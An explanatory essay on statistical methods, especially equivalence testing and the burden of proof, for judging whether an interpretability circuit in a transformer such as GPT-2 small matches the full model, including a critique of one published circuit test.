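# Equivalence testing and the burden of proof for claims that a circuit matches the full model

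## Circuits, full models and the claim that they match

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. One of its main products is the *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers believe performs a single task. Researchers who claim to have found a circuit usually also claim that the circuit, run by itself, behaves on that task like the *full model*, meaning the complete, unmodified network. This second claim matters because researchers go on to study the circuit in place of the model. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, warn that if the circuit does not reproduce the model's behaviour, studying it could lead to false conclusions about the model.

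Nobody can compare a circuit with the full model on every possible prompt, so the claim that they match is a statistical inference from a sample. The usual test assumes that two things are the same and checks for evidence of a difference. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the circuit and the model differ by an amount that matters. Only strong evidence against that assumption supports the claim that they match.

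### The model as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it. Between input and output, the model processes the text in layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

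A transformer is natural to draw as a graph because its parts communicate by addition. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a running sum, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds its output to. The heads within a layer work independently, and their outputs are also added together. The input to any component is therefore the embedded text plus the outputs of the components before it. In the graph, heads and MLPs are nodes, and an edge connects one node to a later node if the first node's output forms part of the second's input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, which gives 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in its graph.

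A circuit is then a subgraph that connects the input text to the logits. The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ...", the sensible next word is "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

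### Running a circuit by itself

A subgraph is not yet something one can run. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put the difficulty simply: each node computes a function of its inputs, and if you delete an edge you still have to supply something in its place. Supplying that something is *ablation*. Hanna and colleagues write the input to a node v as a sum over all the earlier nodes u:

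input to v = Σ [ i · z(u) + (1 − i) · z′(u) ]

Here i is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 otherwise, z(u) is u's output in the current run, and z′(u) is the replacement value. The formula gives the full model when the circuit contains every edge, and when it contains none, the output depends on the prompt only through the replacement values.

There are three common choices for z′.

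- *Zero ablation* supplies zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a kind of built-in constant, and they found the results noisy.
- *Mean ablation* supplies the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, on the pattern of "After Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a bottle of milk to". Such a sentence has no single right answer. Averaging over many of them wipes out what varies (which name) and preserves what stays constant (that a name is due).
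- *Resample ablation* supplies the component's output on one other prompt, the donor. The donor might be a three-name sentence, or the original sentence with its second "John" changed to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

In each case, the components inside the circuit still compute as usual, but on partly replaced inputs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a circuit's score depends heavily on the choice of replacement.

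### Scoring the match

Comparing a circuit with the full model requires a number for each prompt. For IOI, this is usually the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, gives the full model's logits for the milk prompt as 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John". The logit difference is 2.74, which makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable as "John". Subtracting separates the choice between the names from whether a name should come next at all. Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56, with the right name ahead 99.3% of the time.

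Now run the circuit and the full model on the same prompt and subtract again:

d = circuit's score − model's score

The difference d is zero when the circuit and the full model favor the right name equally strongly, negative when the circuit favors it less, and positive when the circuit favors it more. Both negative and positive values are mismatches. Pairing the runs in this way removes much of the variation between prompts, which is large: on the demo's eight test prompts, the full model's score ranges from 1.72 to 5.77.

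The table shows those eight real scores next to made-up scores for an imaginary circuit.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit (invented) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.34 | 2.44 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 3.50 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 2.11 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 3.80 | 2.60 | −1.20 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 2.12 | +0.40 |
| 6 | 5.28 | 4.48 | −0.80 |
| 7 | 2.60 | 2.70 | +0.10 |
| 8 | 5.77 | 5.27 | −0.50 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.15 | −0.40 |

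Papers more often report *faithfulness*, how closely the ablated run reproduces the full model's output, as a ratio. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average score by the model's and got 87%, from a gap of 0.46 logits. The same division gives the imaginary circuit 89%. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, first subtract a floor:

normalised faithfulness = (circuit − floor) / (model − floor)

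The floor is the average score with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit's average equals the floor, and a value of 1 means that it equals the model's average. Hanna and colleagues use the same formula, with the model's score on the donor prompts as the floor. In the TransformerLens demo, where the donor prompts swap the names, that floor is −3.55. The imaginary circuit then gets (3.15 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55), or 94%. The same gap of 0.40 logits therefore gives a value of 89% or 94%, depending on the floor, which is a good reason to consider d itself too.

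A ratio can also exceed 1, because a circuit may well outscore the model if it omits heads that push against the right answer, such as those Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Whether this is good depends on the goal, so Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into a performance ratio, where higher is better, and a circuit–model distance, where zero is best. Only the distance measures how closely the circuit matches the model.

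Ratios are least reliable on single prompts. Miller and colleagues computed one for each IOI prompt and found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that most such extremes occur because the model's own behaviour, the denominator, is small, not because the circuit is broken. The paired difference avoids this problem because it has no denominator.

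### Where chance enters

If the circuit, the prompt and the replacement values are fixed, the network returns the same logits every time. Randomness comes only from sampling, which enters at two points.

One choice is which prompts to use. Wang and colleagues generated theirs by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The claim that a circuit matches the model applies to every prompt this procedure could produce, but any experiment tests only some of them.

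The other source of random variation is the choice of replacement activations. Under resample ablation, a different donor gives a different d for the same prompt. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran each of 100 test prompts with three donors and averaged within each prompt before averaging across prompts. That is the right order, because extra donors don't add prompts and the sample size stays at 100. Mean ablation has a less obvious version of the problem, since the mean comes from a finite set of sentences. Wang and colleagues used around seven for each template. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score rises steadily with the number of sentences in the average, so a small reference set can shift the score as well as make it noisier. The MIB benchmark avoids the issue by fixing one donor for each prompt, so only the choice of prompts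 is random.

The circuit that a search finds may also depend partly on chance. Wu and colleagues discuss how a search can return a different circuit when it runs on a fresh sample from the same task. A test can treat the circuit as fixed only if researchers run the test on prompts that they did not use to find the circuit.

### The vocabulary of testing

The eight prompts in the table are not quite independent random draws, because the demo uses four sentences, each in two versions. If they were, how much could we learn from them about the average d over *all* IOI prompts?

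A test begins with a *null hypothesis*, a statement presumed true until the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Here the null hypothesis is that the true average of d is zero. The sample average is −0.40. The individual values of d have a standard deviation of about 0.60, so the average of eight values has a standard error of 0.60/√8, or 0.21, which puts the sample average 1.9 standard errors below zero. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the null hypothesis is true, here about 0.10. Researchers choose a threshold in advance, usually 0.05, and reject the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. The p-value here is above 0.05, so the test does not reject the null hypothesis.

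The p-value of 0.10 does not mean there is a 10% probability that the circuit and model agree. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found this mistake and several related ones to be widespread, even among people with advanced statistical training.

A test can reject a null hypothesis that is true (a Type I error) or fail to reject one that is false (a Type II error). The threshold of 0.05 limits how often Type I errors happen, but not Type II errors. The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects its null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false in some stated way. If the true average of d is −0.46, the gap that Wang and colleagues measured, and the spread is the same as in the table, a test on eight prompts detects the difference a little less than half the time.

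A *confidence interval* gives a range instead of a verdict. The 95% interval for the imaginary circuit runs from −0.90 to +0.10. If one repeatedly drew new samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. The interval also contains every value that the test would not reject at the 0.05 threshold, including both zero and −0.90, a difference a quarter the size of the model's own average score.

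### Three claims of different strength

The literature uses "faithful" loosely, to mean several things. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as the circuit's ability to do the task as well as the whole model, but report 87%. Hanna and colleagues call a circuit faithful if ablating everything outside it does not change the model's behaviour on the task, but aim for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a program to search for circuits, requires only that the prediction barely changes.

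The weakest claim is that the circuit *beats random circuits*. Shi and colleagues test this by checking whether the circuit comes closer to the model than 90% of randomly drawn subgraphs do. They test equivalence separately. Passing the first test rules out the possibility that just any subgraph would have done as well. But most random subgraphs of modest size presumably do very badly at the task, so a circuit could beat nearly all of them while recovering only a fifth of the model's behaviour.

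A stronger claim is that the circuit *recovers most of the behaviour*, and the 85% target is a typical threshold. Not every circuit meets such a target. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that circuits usually account for 60–80% of behavioural variance, though that is a different measure from a ratio of average scores. The target also sets only a minimum, so a circuit with a much stronger preference than the model's would pass.

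The strongest of the three claims is that the circuit *is equivalent to the model*, meaning that the true average of d lies between −δ and +δ. The equivalence margin, δ, is the smallest difference that would matter, and stating the claim requires choosing it. Equivalence testing applies only to this claim. If the true gap for the IOI circuit is the 0.46 logits that Wang and colleagues measured, the circuit is equivalent to GPT-2 small on this score for δ = 0.5 but not for δ = 0.2, although it recovers 87% of the model's score either way.

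## Why finding no difference does not show equivalence

The test on the imaginary circuit's eight prompts gave a p-value of 0.10, so it found no significant difference between the circuit and the full model. This doesn't show that the two match. The true gap may be small, or there may be too few prompts to detect a large one, and we can't tell which from the p-value alone.

### Absence of evidence

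Medical statisticians have long warned against this inference. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for variceal bleeding (bleeding from swollen veins). The trial enrolled 100 patients, although a reported calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. If the treatments had differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5% chance of finding a significant difference. A test at the usual threshold also has a 5% chance of finding one when the treatments are identical, so a non-significant result was almost no evidence that the treatments were equivalent. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

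Altman and Bland also cite a review of 71 trials with p-values above 0.1, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. Several non-significant results together are not evidence of no effect either. Only five of 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack found a significant effect, but when researchers pooled the trials, they found that the drugs reduced mortality by 22%.

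### Few prompts protect the claim

A difference test also gives researchers an incentive to test their circuit on very few prompts. The circuit passes if the test finds no significant difference, and each additional prompt makes a real gap easier to detect. The table below gives the probability of passing for two circuits, assuming that the values of d follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.60, as in the eight-prompt example. One circuit has a true average gap of 0.46 logits, the figure that Wang and colleagues measured for the IOI circuit. The other has a gap of 0.01 logits, about 0.3% of GPT-2 small's average score on the IOI task.

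| Prompts | Passes with a gap of 0.46 | Passes with a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 95% |
| 8 | 54% | 95% |
| 16 | 18% | 95% |
| 32 | 1% | 95% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | 62% |
| 100,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With four prompts, the worse circuit usually passes, but with 100,000, the number Wang and colleagues used to measure GPT-2 small's average score, even the nearly perfect circuit fails. The last row is a realistic case because prompts are easy to generate. A circuit leaves out most of the network, so its average score will almost never equal the model's exactly. Exact equality is therefore known to be false before the experiment begins, and a large enough sample will lead the test to reject it.

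### Three null hypotheses

Both problems come from the choice of null hypothesis. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026), a paper on comparing whole probability distributions, compares three possible nulls. Applied to the average of d, they are:

| Null hypothesis | Who must supply the evidence | Result with too few prompts | Result with very many prompts and a trivial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
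| The true average is exactly zero (difference test) | Whoever doubts the circuit | The claim survives | The claim fails |
| The true average is between −δ and +δ (tolerant difference test) | Whoever doubts the circuit | The claim survives | The claim survives |
| The true average is at least δ away from zero (equivalence test) | Whoever claims a match | The claim lacks support | The data support the claim |

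Adding a tolerance δ fixes the problem with large samples, since a gap of 0.01 logits no longer counts against the circuit. But a researcher can still avoid having the claim refuted by collecting too little data, and the tolerance makes this easier because a critic now has to show that the gap is larger than δ.

The imaginary circuit shows how much the conclusion depends on the initial presumption. With δ = 0.5, the data from the eight prompts do not reject exact equality, a gap smaller than 0.5, or a gap of 0.5 or more. The sample average of −0.40 is within the 0.5 margin, but it is less than half a standard error from −0.5, so the data cannot rule out a gap of 0.5 or more. They settle very little, yet a researcher who began by presuming a match could still present them as success. Only the equivalence test prevents this, because it presumes a gap of at least 0.5 and requires evidence against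 that presumption to support a claim of equivalence.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Drug regulators faced this problem early because of generic medicines. *Statistical issues in bioequivalence* (Senn, 2014) explains that a company may want to use the evidence for a registered formulation of a drug to justify a new one, which could spare it a long and expensive development programme. Regulators generally require the company to show that the two formulations are effectively equivalent, usually by comparing how the body absorbs them. Researchers make a similar inference when they study a circuit and attribute what they learn to the full model.

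If regulators had used a difference test, a company could have improved its chances of passing by running a small, noisy study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came to reject that method, and its guidance describes the standard procedure as inappropriate for assessing bioequivalence. In July 1992, the FDA recommended two one-sided tests, which put the burden of proof on the company. Equivalence criteria remain part of drug regulation, and the FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026) advises companies on using them. A tutorial on medical statistics, *Establishing Equivalence or Non-Inferiority in Clinical Trials*, calls it inadmissible to treat a non-significant difference as proof that two treatments are equivalent.

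Ecologists reached the same position while checking computer models of forests against measurements of real trees. Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, observe that researchers had commonly taken "the model is acceptable" as the null hypothesis, which made a model more likely to pass when the test had low power. They proposed using "the model is unacceptable" as the null instead. Robinson, Duursma and Marshall (2005), in *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation*, argue that more observations should give a good model a better chance of being shown valid, whereas under a difference test they give critics a better chance of finding some flaw in it.

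In circuit research, the circuit corresponds to the forest model, since both are simplified accounts proposed by researchers, and the full neural network corresponds to the forest. But interpretability researchers can usually generate more prompts far more easily than foresters can measure more trees, so they have less excuse for an inconclusive test.

Reversing the burden of proof can also change the conclusion about a model already in use. In *A validation and evaluation of the Prognosis individual-tree basal area increment model*, Froese and Robinson (2007) tested a model that predicts growth in the cross-sectional area of tree trunks, using a large set of independent measurements from the region where foresters normally apply it. The equivalence tests did not validate the model as a predictive tool under the chosen criteria, although they usually validated its structure as a theory.

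Some research on language models already uses equivalence tests. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computations of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. The measure was the probability that a model's answer ranks an altered run above an unaltered one, with 0.5 meaning chance. Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the result was about 0.5007. A difference test could have shown only that this was not significantly different from chance. Ferrara's equivalence test bounded the advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points, which limits how large an undetected ability could be.

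### The power approach

Researchers who saw the weakness of a non-significant result did not always change the null hypothesis. Many tried to repair the difference test by adding a calculation of its power. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, examined the version that had been standard in bioequivalence studies. It has two steps:

1. Test for exact equality at the 0.05 threshold. If the difference is significant, do not conclude equivalence.
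2. If it is not significant, use the spread in the data to estimate the power that the test would have had against a true difference of δ. If that power is at least 80%, conclude equivalence.

A gap as large as δ would probably have produced a significant result, so the lack of one seems to show that the gap is probably smaller than δ.

The first step still penalises precision. Suppose that δ is 0.5 and that a researcher finds the same average gap for a circuit, −0.30 logits with a standard deviation of 0.60, with 16 prompts and with 144.

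| | 16 prompts | 144 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.62 to +0.02 | −0.40 to −0.20 |
| Power approach | Equivalent | Not shown to be equivalent |
| Equivalence test | Not shown to be equivalent | Equivalent |

The power approach accepts the circuit when the interval extends well past the margin, but not when the interval is well inside it. The larger study shows that the gap is real, and the first step disqualifies the circuit for any real gap, even one too small to matter. Schuirmann gives a similar example with a margin of 20 units and an observed difference of 10. The approach concludes equivalence if the standard error is 6, but not if it is 2.

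The error rate is also hard to control. Schuirmann calculated that the approach's maximum chance of declaring two drugs equivalent when they differ by the margin was about 6% in a study of 12 subjects and nearly 12% in a much larger one, and that it approaches 20% as studies grow. Many users believed the maximum was 5%, because the first step uses a threshold of 0.05. Others put it at 20%, because the required power is 80%.

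That maximum occurs only at an intermediate level of precision. In very precise studies, the risk of falsely declaring equivalence falls almost to zero, but the chance of correctly declaring it also falls sharply. In Schuirmann's example of a study whose standard error was one eighth of the margin, the power approach had almost no chance of declaring equivalence when the true difference was 60% of the margin, well within the limits. Two one-sided tests keep the risk of false equivalence at or below a level the researcher chooses. When Schuirmann set that level to match the power approach's maximum error rate, the two one-sided tests did at least as well as the power approach across the entire range of acceptable differences. *Post hoc Power*, a page by the bioequivalence consultancy BEBAC, now describes the power approach as being of historical interest only.

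### Power computed from the observed effect

Researchers also try to defend a non-significant result by assuming that the true gap equals the observed one and calculating the power to detect a gap of that size. They treat high power as a reason to trust the result. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended power calculations after an experiment, and at least two journals whose policies asked for them.

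This "observed power" contains no information beyond the p-value. Let z be the average gap divided by its standard error. For a simple one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold,

p-value = 1 − Φ(z)

observed power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − z)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Both quantities depend only on z, so anyone who knows one can calculate the other. When the p-value is exactly 0.05, z is 1.645 and the observed power is 50%. Every non-significant result from this test therefore has observed power below 50%. The reassuring combination of a non-significant result and high observed power cannot occur.

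Observed power can also rank two circuits in the wrong order. Suppose that large-sample two-sided tests give circuit A a z of 0.5 (p = 0.62, observed power 8%) and circuit B a z of 1.8 (p = 0.07, observed power 44%). Neither differs significantly from the model. B's data come closer to ruling out equality, but someone who relies on observed power would conclude that B has the stronger evidence for a match. Hoenig and Heisey call this the *power approach paradox*. They recommend looking at the confidence interval instead, since it shows which gaps the data have not excluded.

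Some power calculations done after an experiment are still valid. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) points out that most warnings concern calculations that plug in the effect estimated from the completed study. It is reasonable to calculate how often a published design, with its number of prompts and a plausible spread, would detect a gap of 0.46 logits. The result describes how informative the experiment could have been, regardless of the gap it found. Hoenig and Heisey object to using power as evidence about the true gap.

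### When presuming a match is reasonable

In exploratory work, there is a good case for presuming that a circuit matches the full model until a test shows a difference. A researcher who has run an automated search may have dozens of candidate circuits and want to discard the bad ones quickly. Discarding a good circuit may then do more harm than keeping a bad one for another round of testing. Hoenig and Heisey argue more generally that the choice of null hypothesis should depend on which mistake matters more.

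A hypothetical pool of 100 candidate circuits contains 20 good ones, with a true average gap of zero, and 80 bad ones, with a gap of 0.46 logits. Each is tested on eight prompts, with the same spread as before. On average, a difference test would keep 19 of the good circuits and discard 37 of the bad ones. An equivalence test with δ = 0.46 would accept no more than about four of the bad circuits but keep only about six of the good ones. Many researchers would sensibly prefer the difference test for a first pass.

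Shi and colleagues presumed that circuit and model match to within a tolerance, and their test still rejected all four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. These rejections are informative because a lack of data cannot explain them.

Surviving the difference test does not show that a circuit is equivalent to the model. In the imaginary search, 62 candidates would survive, and 43 of them would have the larger gap. A researcher could reasonably keep all 62 as candidates, but calling any one of them equivalent would require an equivalence test on fresh prompts, with enough prompts to give a good circuit a fair chance of passing.

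## The published circuit test that presumes equivalence

One published circuit test is called an "equivalence test", but it starts from the assumption that the circuit matches the full model, which is what a researcher would want to establish. Shi and colleagues designed it as part of a larger attempt to check whether language models carry out tasks with small parts of their networks. They propose that an ideal circuit should do the task as well as the full model, that the rest of the network should be unable to do the task without it, and that the circuit should contain no unnecessary edges. They wrote a strict test for each property and applied all three to six circuits from the literature.

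### The null hypothesis and the p-value

The equivalence test uses d, the circuit's score minus the model's score on a prompt, but keeps only its sign. Call a prompt a win for the circuit if d is above zero. If the circuit is as good as the model, Shi and colleagues reason, each should have the same chance of outscoring the other. Their null hypothesis is

|P(d > 0) − 1/2| < ε

where P(d > 0) is the probability that the circuit wins on a randomly drawn prompt and ε is a tolerance, which they set at 0.1. The null hypothesis is therefore true of any circuit whose long-run share of wins lies between 0.4 and 0.6. This makes it a tolerant difference test, which a circuit passes if the data do not reject the null hypothesis.

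If the circuit wins on k of n prompts, the test statistic is the distance between its share of wins and one half:

t = |k/n − 1/2|

A large t counts against the circuit in either direction, so a circuit that nearly always wins fails just like one that nearly always loses. The p-value is the probability of a t at least this large, calculated at the edge of the tolerated range, where large values are most likely. With ε = 0.1 the edge is a win probability of 0.6 (0.4 gives the same answer), and the calculation adds up binomial probabilities:

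p = Σ C(n, j) · 0.6^j · 0.4^(n − j), over every j for which |j/n − 1/2| ≥ t

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts out of n. Shi and colleagues reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05.

The imaginary circuit from the first section wins on three of its eight prompts, so t is 0.125. Only four wins would be closer to one half, so every other result is at least as extreme, and p is 0.77. The circuit passes easily, even though the same eight prompts could not rule out an average gap of half a logit or more.

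### Results for six circuits

Four of the six circuits are natural, meaning that researchers found them in trained models. Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The Greater-Than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The other two come from much smaller transformers. The Docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, and the Induction circuit continues a pattern from earlier in the text, for example by predicting the "ley" in a second "Dursley".

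The remaining two circuits are synthetic. They come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so each circuit is known in advance. One program reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x.

None of the natural circuits passed the equivalence test. The table gives the share of prompts on which each circuit beat the full model. Its last two columns are a reconstruction, and the p-values assume the sample sizes in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an automated search called ACDC. Shi and colleagues state that they use that paper's experimental configuration.

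| Circuit | Share of wins | Sample size in the ACDC paper | p-value at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 0.03 | 40 sequences | below 0.001 |
| IOI | 0.24 | 50 prompts | 0.013 |
| Greater-Than | 0.07 | 100 prompts | below 0.001 |
| Docstring | 0.10 | not given | – |

The sample sizes have to be reconstructed because Shi and colleagues report only one of them, the 40 Induction sequences. There are no prompt counts in their reproducibility checklist or in the README for *Circuitry*, the blei-lab software that accompanies the paper, although the README has instructions for rerunning each test. The reconstruction is at least consistent with the reported shares, since 12 wins out of 50 is exactly 0.24, and one win out of 40 is 0.025, which rounds to 0.03. If it is right, the IOI prompts all follow a single sentence template, so the result covers a narrower version of the task than Wang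 and colleagues studied with 15 templates.

The ticks in the paper's main results table must stand for passes, although the caption says that a tick means the test rejected the null hypothesis and a cross means it did not. All four natural circuits have crosses for equivalence. By the caption's definition, the test did not reject a match for any of them, so all four would have passed. According to the appendix, however, none passed, and their low shares of wins are consistent with that. The appendix also counts a retained null hypothesis as a pass in the independence test. The caption has the same wording in the conference proceedings version by Shi and colleagues. The slip is easy to make because in most research, and in some of the paper's other tests, researchers hope to reject the null hypothesis.

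### The same circuit with fewer prompts

The IOI circuit would probably have passed if the experiment had been smaller. With 20 prompts, its share of 0.24 rounds to five wins, so t is 0.25. If the true probability of a win is 0.6, the probability of a result at least that extreme (five wins or fewer, or 15 or more) is about 0.13, and the circuit passes. With 100 prompts and 24 wins, p is below 0.001 and the circuit clearly fails.

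The tolerance helps the circuit here. If ε were zero, the null hypothesis would require a win probability of exactly one half, and the circuit would fail with five wins out of 20 (p = 0.04). Allowing any win probability from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the p-value to 0.13.

Besides these p-values for particular results, we can ask how often a circuit would pass if we repeated the experiment many times and its true share of wins were 0.24, well outside the tolerated range.

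| Prompts | Most wins with which a losing circuit still fails | Chance of passing with a true share of 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | none: every result passes | 100% |
| 20 | 3 | 74% |
| 50 | 13 | 30% |
| 100 | 31 | 4% |

The first row follows from the formula. With six prompts, the most extreme results are zero wins and six wins. At a win probability of 0.6, their combined probability is 0.0508, just above the threshold, so even a circuit that loses to the model on every prompt passes. The test needs at least seven prompts before it can reject any circuit.

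With 50 prompts, the likely size of the actual experiment, the IOI circuit's failure is a real finding, but about three in ten repetitions would have ended with a pass. The other three verdicts are more secure. The Induction and Greater-Than circuits lost so consistently that their p-values are tiny at the assumed sample sizes. For the Docstring circuit, even one win in ten prompts would still lead to rejection, with a p-value of 0.048.

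### What the sign of d leaves out

Counting wins has three advantages. It does not require d to follow a normal distribution, it gives an outlier prompt no more weight than any other, and it puts different tasks on a common scale. The score is a difference in logits for IOI, a difference in probabilities for Greater-Than and a log probability for Induction, so a margin in logits could not apply to all three, but a tolerance of 0.1 on the share of wins can.

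However, the test ignores how large the differences are. A circuit that falls short of the full model by 0.01 logits on every IOI prompt has a share of wins of zero, so it fails as soon as there are seven prompts. A second circuit scores five logits too high on a random half of the prompts and five too low on the rest. A five-logit drop is enough to turn many right answers into wrong ones, since GPT-2 small's average score is only about 3.5. But this circuit's true share of wins is exactly one half, which satisfies the null hypothesis, so it will nearly always pass however many prompts the researcher adds.

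The problem is milder in real circuits. The average scores that Conmy and colleagues measured for three of the circuits can be compared with the win rates that Shi and colleagues report.

| Circuit | Full model's average score | Circuit's average score | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 84% | 72% | 0.07 |
| IOI | 4.11 | 3.24 | 0.24 |
| Docstring | 0.48 | −1.6 | 0.10 |

The Greater-Than circuit keeps about 86% of the full model's score, compared with 79% for the IOI circuit, but it beats the full model far less often, possibly because its shortfall varies less from prompt to prompt. The Docstring circuit on average prefers a wrong argument name to the right one, yet it beats the full model about as often as the Greater-Than circuit does. Win rates alone therefore don't show which of these two circuits still does its task.

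The sign statistic also changes the claim being tested. Equivalence as defined in the first section concerns the average of d, whereas the null hypothesis of Shi and colleagues concerns how often d is positive, and neither condition implies the other. A circuit could slightly outperform the full model on 90% of prompts but do much worse on the other 10%, so that d averages zero.

### Exact copies and ties

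An exact copy of the full model should pass any equivalence test, but it fails this one if a researcher applies the formula as written. The copy always gets the same score as the model, so d is always zero and P(d > 0) is 0. That is 0.5 away from one half, which is outside the tolerance of 0.1. With 20 prompts, the p-value is about 0.00004.

The test starts from the reasonable idea that the circuit and the model should be equally likely to outscore each other. An exact copy meets that condition, since both chances are zero. But the test's formula requires the circuit to win about half the time, which is equivalent only if ties never happen.

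Shi and colleagues ran into this with the two Tracr circuits, which perform identically to the full model by design. They left both out of the sign test and say in the appendix that the null hypothesis is true for these circuits but the test cannot be applied. By the written formula, the null hypothesis is false for them. The results table nevertheless gives both circuits a tick for equivalence. Shi and colleagues take the success of the synthetic circuits as support for the validity of their tests, but that argument doesn't extend to the equivalence test, which they ran only on the other four circuits, all of which failed.

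The usual fix is to drop the ties and count only wins and losses. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a paper on whether modified AI agents really improve on a benchmark, uses this kind of sign test and sets the p-value to 1 if every pair is tied. That makes sense when the null hypothesis is no improvement, because ties alone are not evidence of improvement.

For a circuit, the same rule would discard the evidence that an exact copy matches the model. A thousand exact ties are about the best evidence of a match that sampling could provide, but once they are dropped, the copy passes only because the test has no data left. A circuit that had never been run would pass for the same reason. Dropping ties can also make a good circuit fail. If a circuit matches the model exactly on 990 of 1,000 prompts and falls slightly short on the other ten, the test is left with ten losses and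 no wins, and it rejects the match with a p-value of 0.006.

Exact ties are probably rare for natural circuits, whose scores can take almost any value, so they are unlikely to have affected the four published failures. But near-ties cause the same problem. As a circuit gets closer to the full model, d shrinks towards zero on every prompt, but the share of wins need not move towards one half. If the circuit always scores slightly lower than the full model, the share stays at zero until the scores match exactly. A researcher using this test to improve a circuit could make steady progress without seeing the result change.

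### The independence test

In the second strict test, a researcher ablates the circuit and runs the rest of the network. Shi and colleagues argue that if the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the remaining network's scores should have no relationship to the full model's scores. Their null hypothesis is that the two sets of scores are statistically independent. The ideal result is again presumed true, this time with no tolerance.

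They measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is larger for stronger relationships and can detect curved as well as straight-line ones. To test whether an observed value could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffle the full model's scores among the prompts, which breaks any real connection, and recompute HSIC each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a higher HSIC than the real data.

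| Circuit | HSIC | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 0.001 | 0.669 | passes |
| IOI | 0.001 | 0.01 | fails |
| Docstring | 0.001 | 0.01 | fails |
| Greater-Than | 0.000 | 0.000 | fails |

Induction is the only natural circuit that passes, but its measured dependence matches that of two failing circuits to three decimal places. The Greater-Than circuit fails despite having a lower measured dependence.

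This is not a contradiction, because HSIC depends on the units of the scores and on a smoothing setting, so 0.001 on one task may mean something quite different from 0.001 on another. The p-value also depends on how much dependence the shuffled data show by chance, which tends to be greater in small samples. The Induction result therefore has at least two possible explanations. Ablating the circuit may have removed nearly everything relevant to the task, or 40 sequences may have been too few to detect what remained. The p-value of 0.669 does not distinguish between them. One could investigate by constructing data with a known amount of dependence, running the test on many samples of 40, and counting how often it rejects independence.

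For Induction, Shi and colleagues replaced the ablated signals with zeros, but for the other natural circuits they used values from altered prompts. Zeros may do more damage to the remaining network. If so, Induction's scores are weaker evidence of how completely the circuit captures the task.

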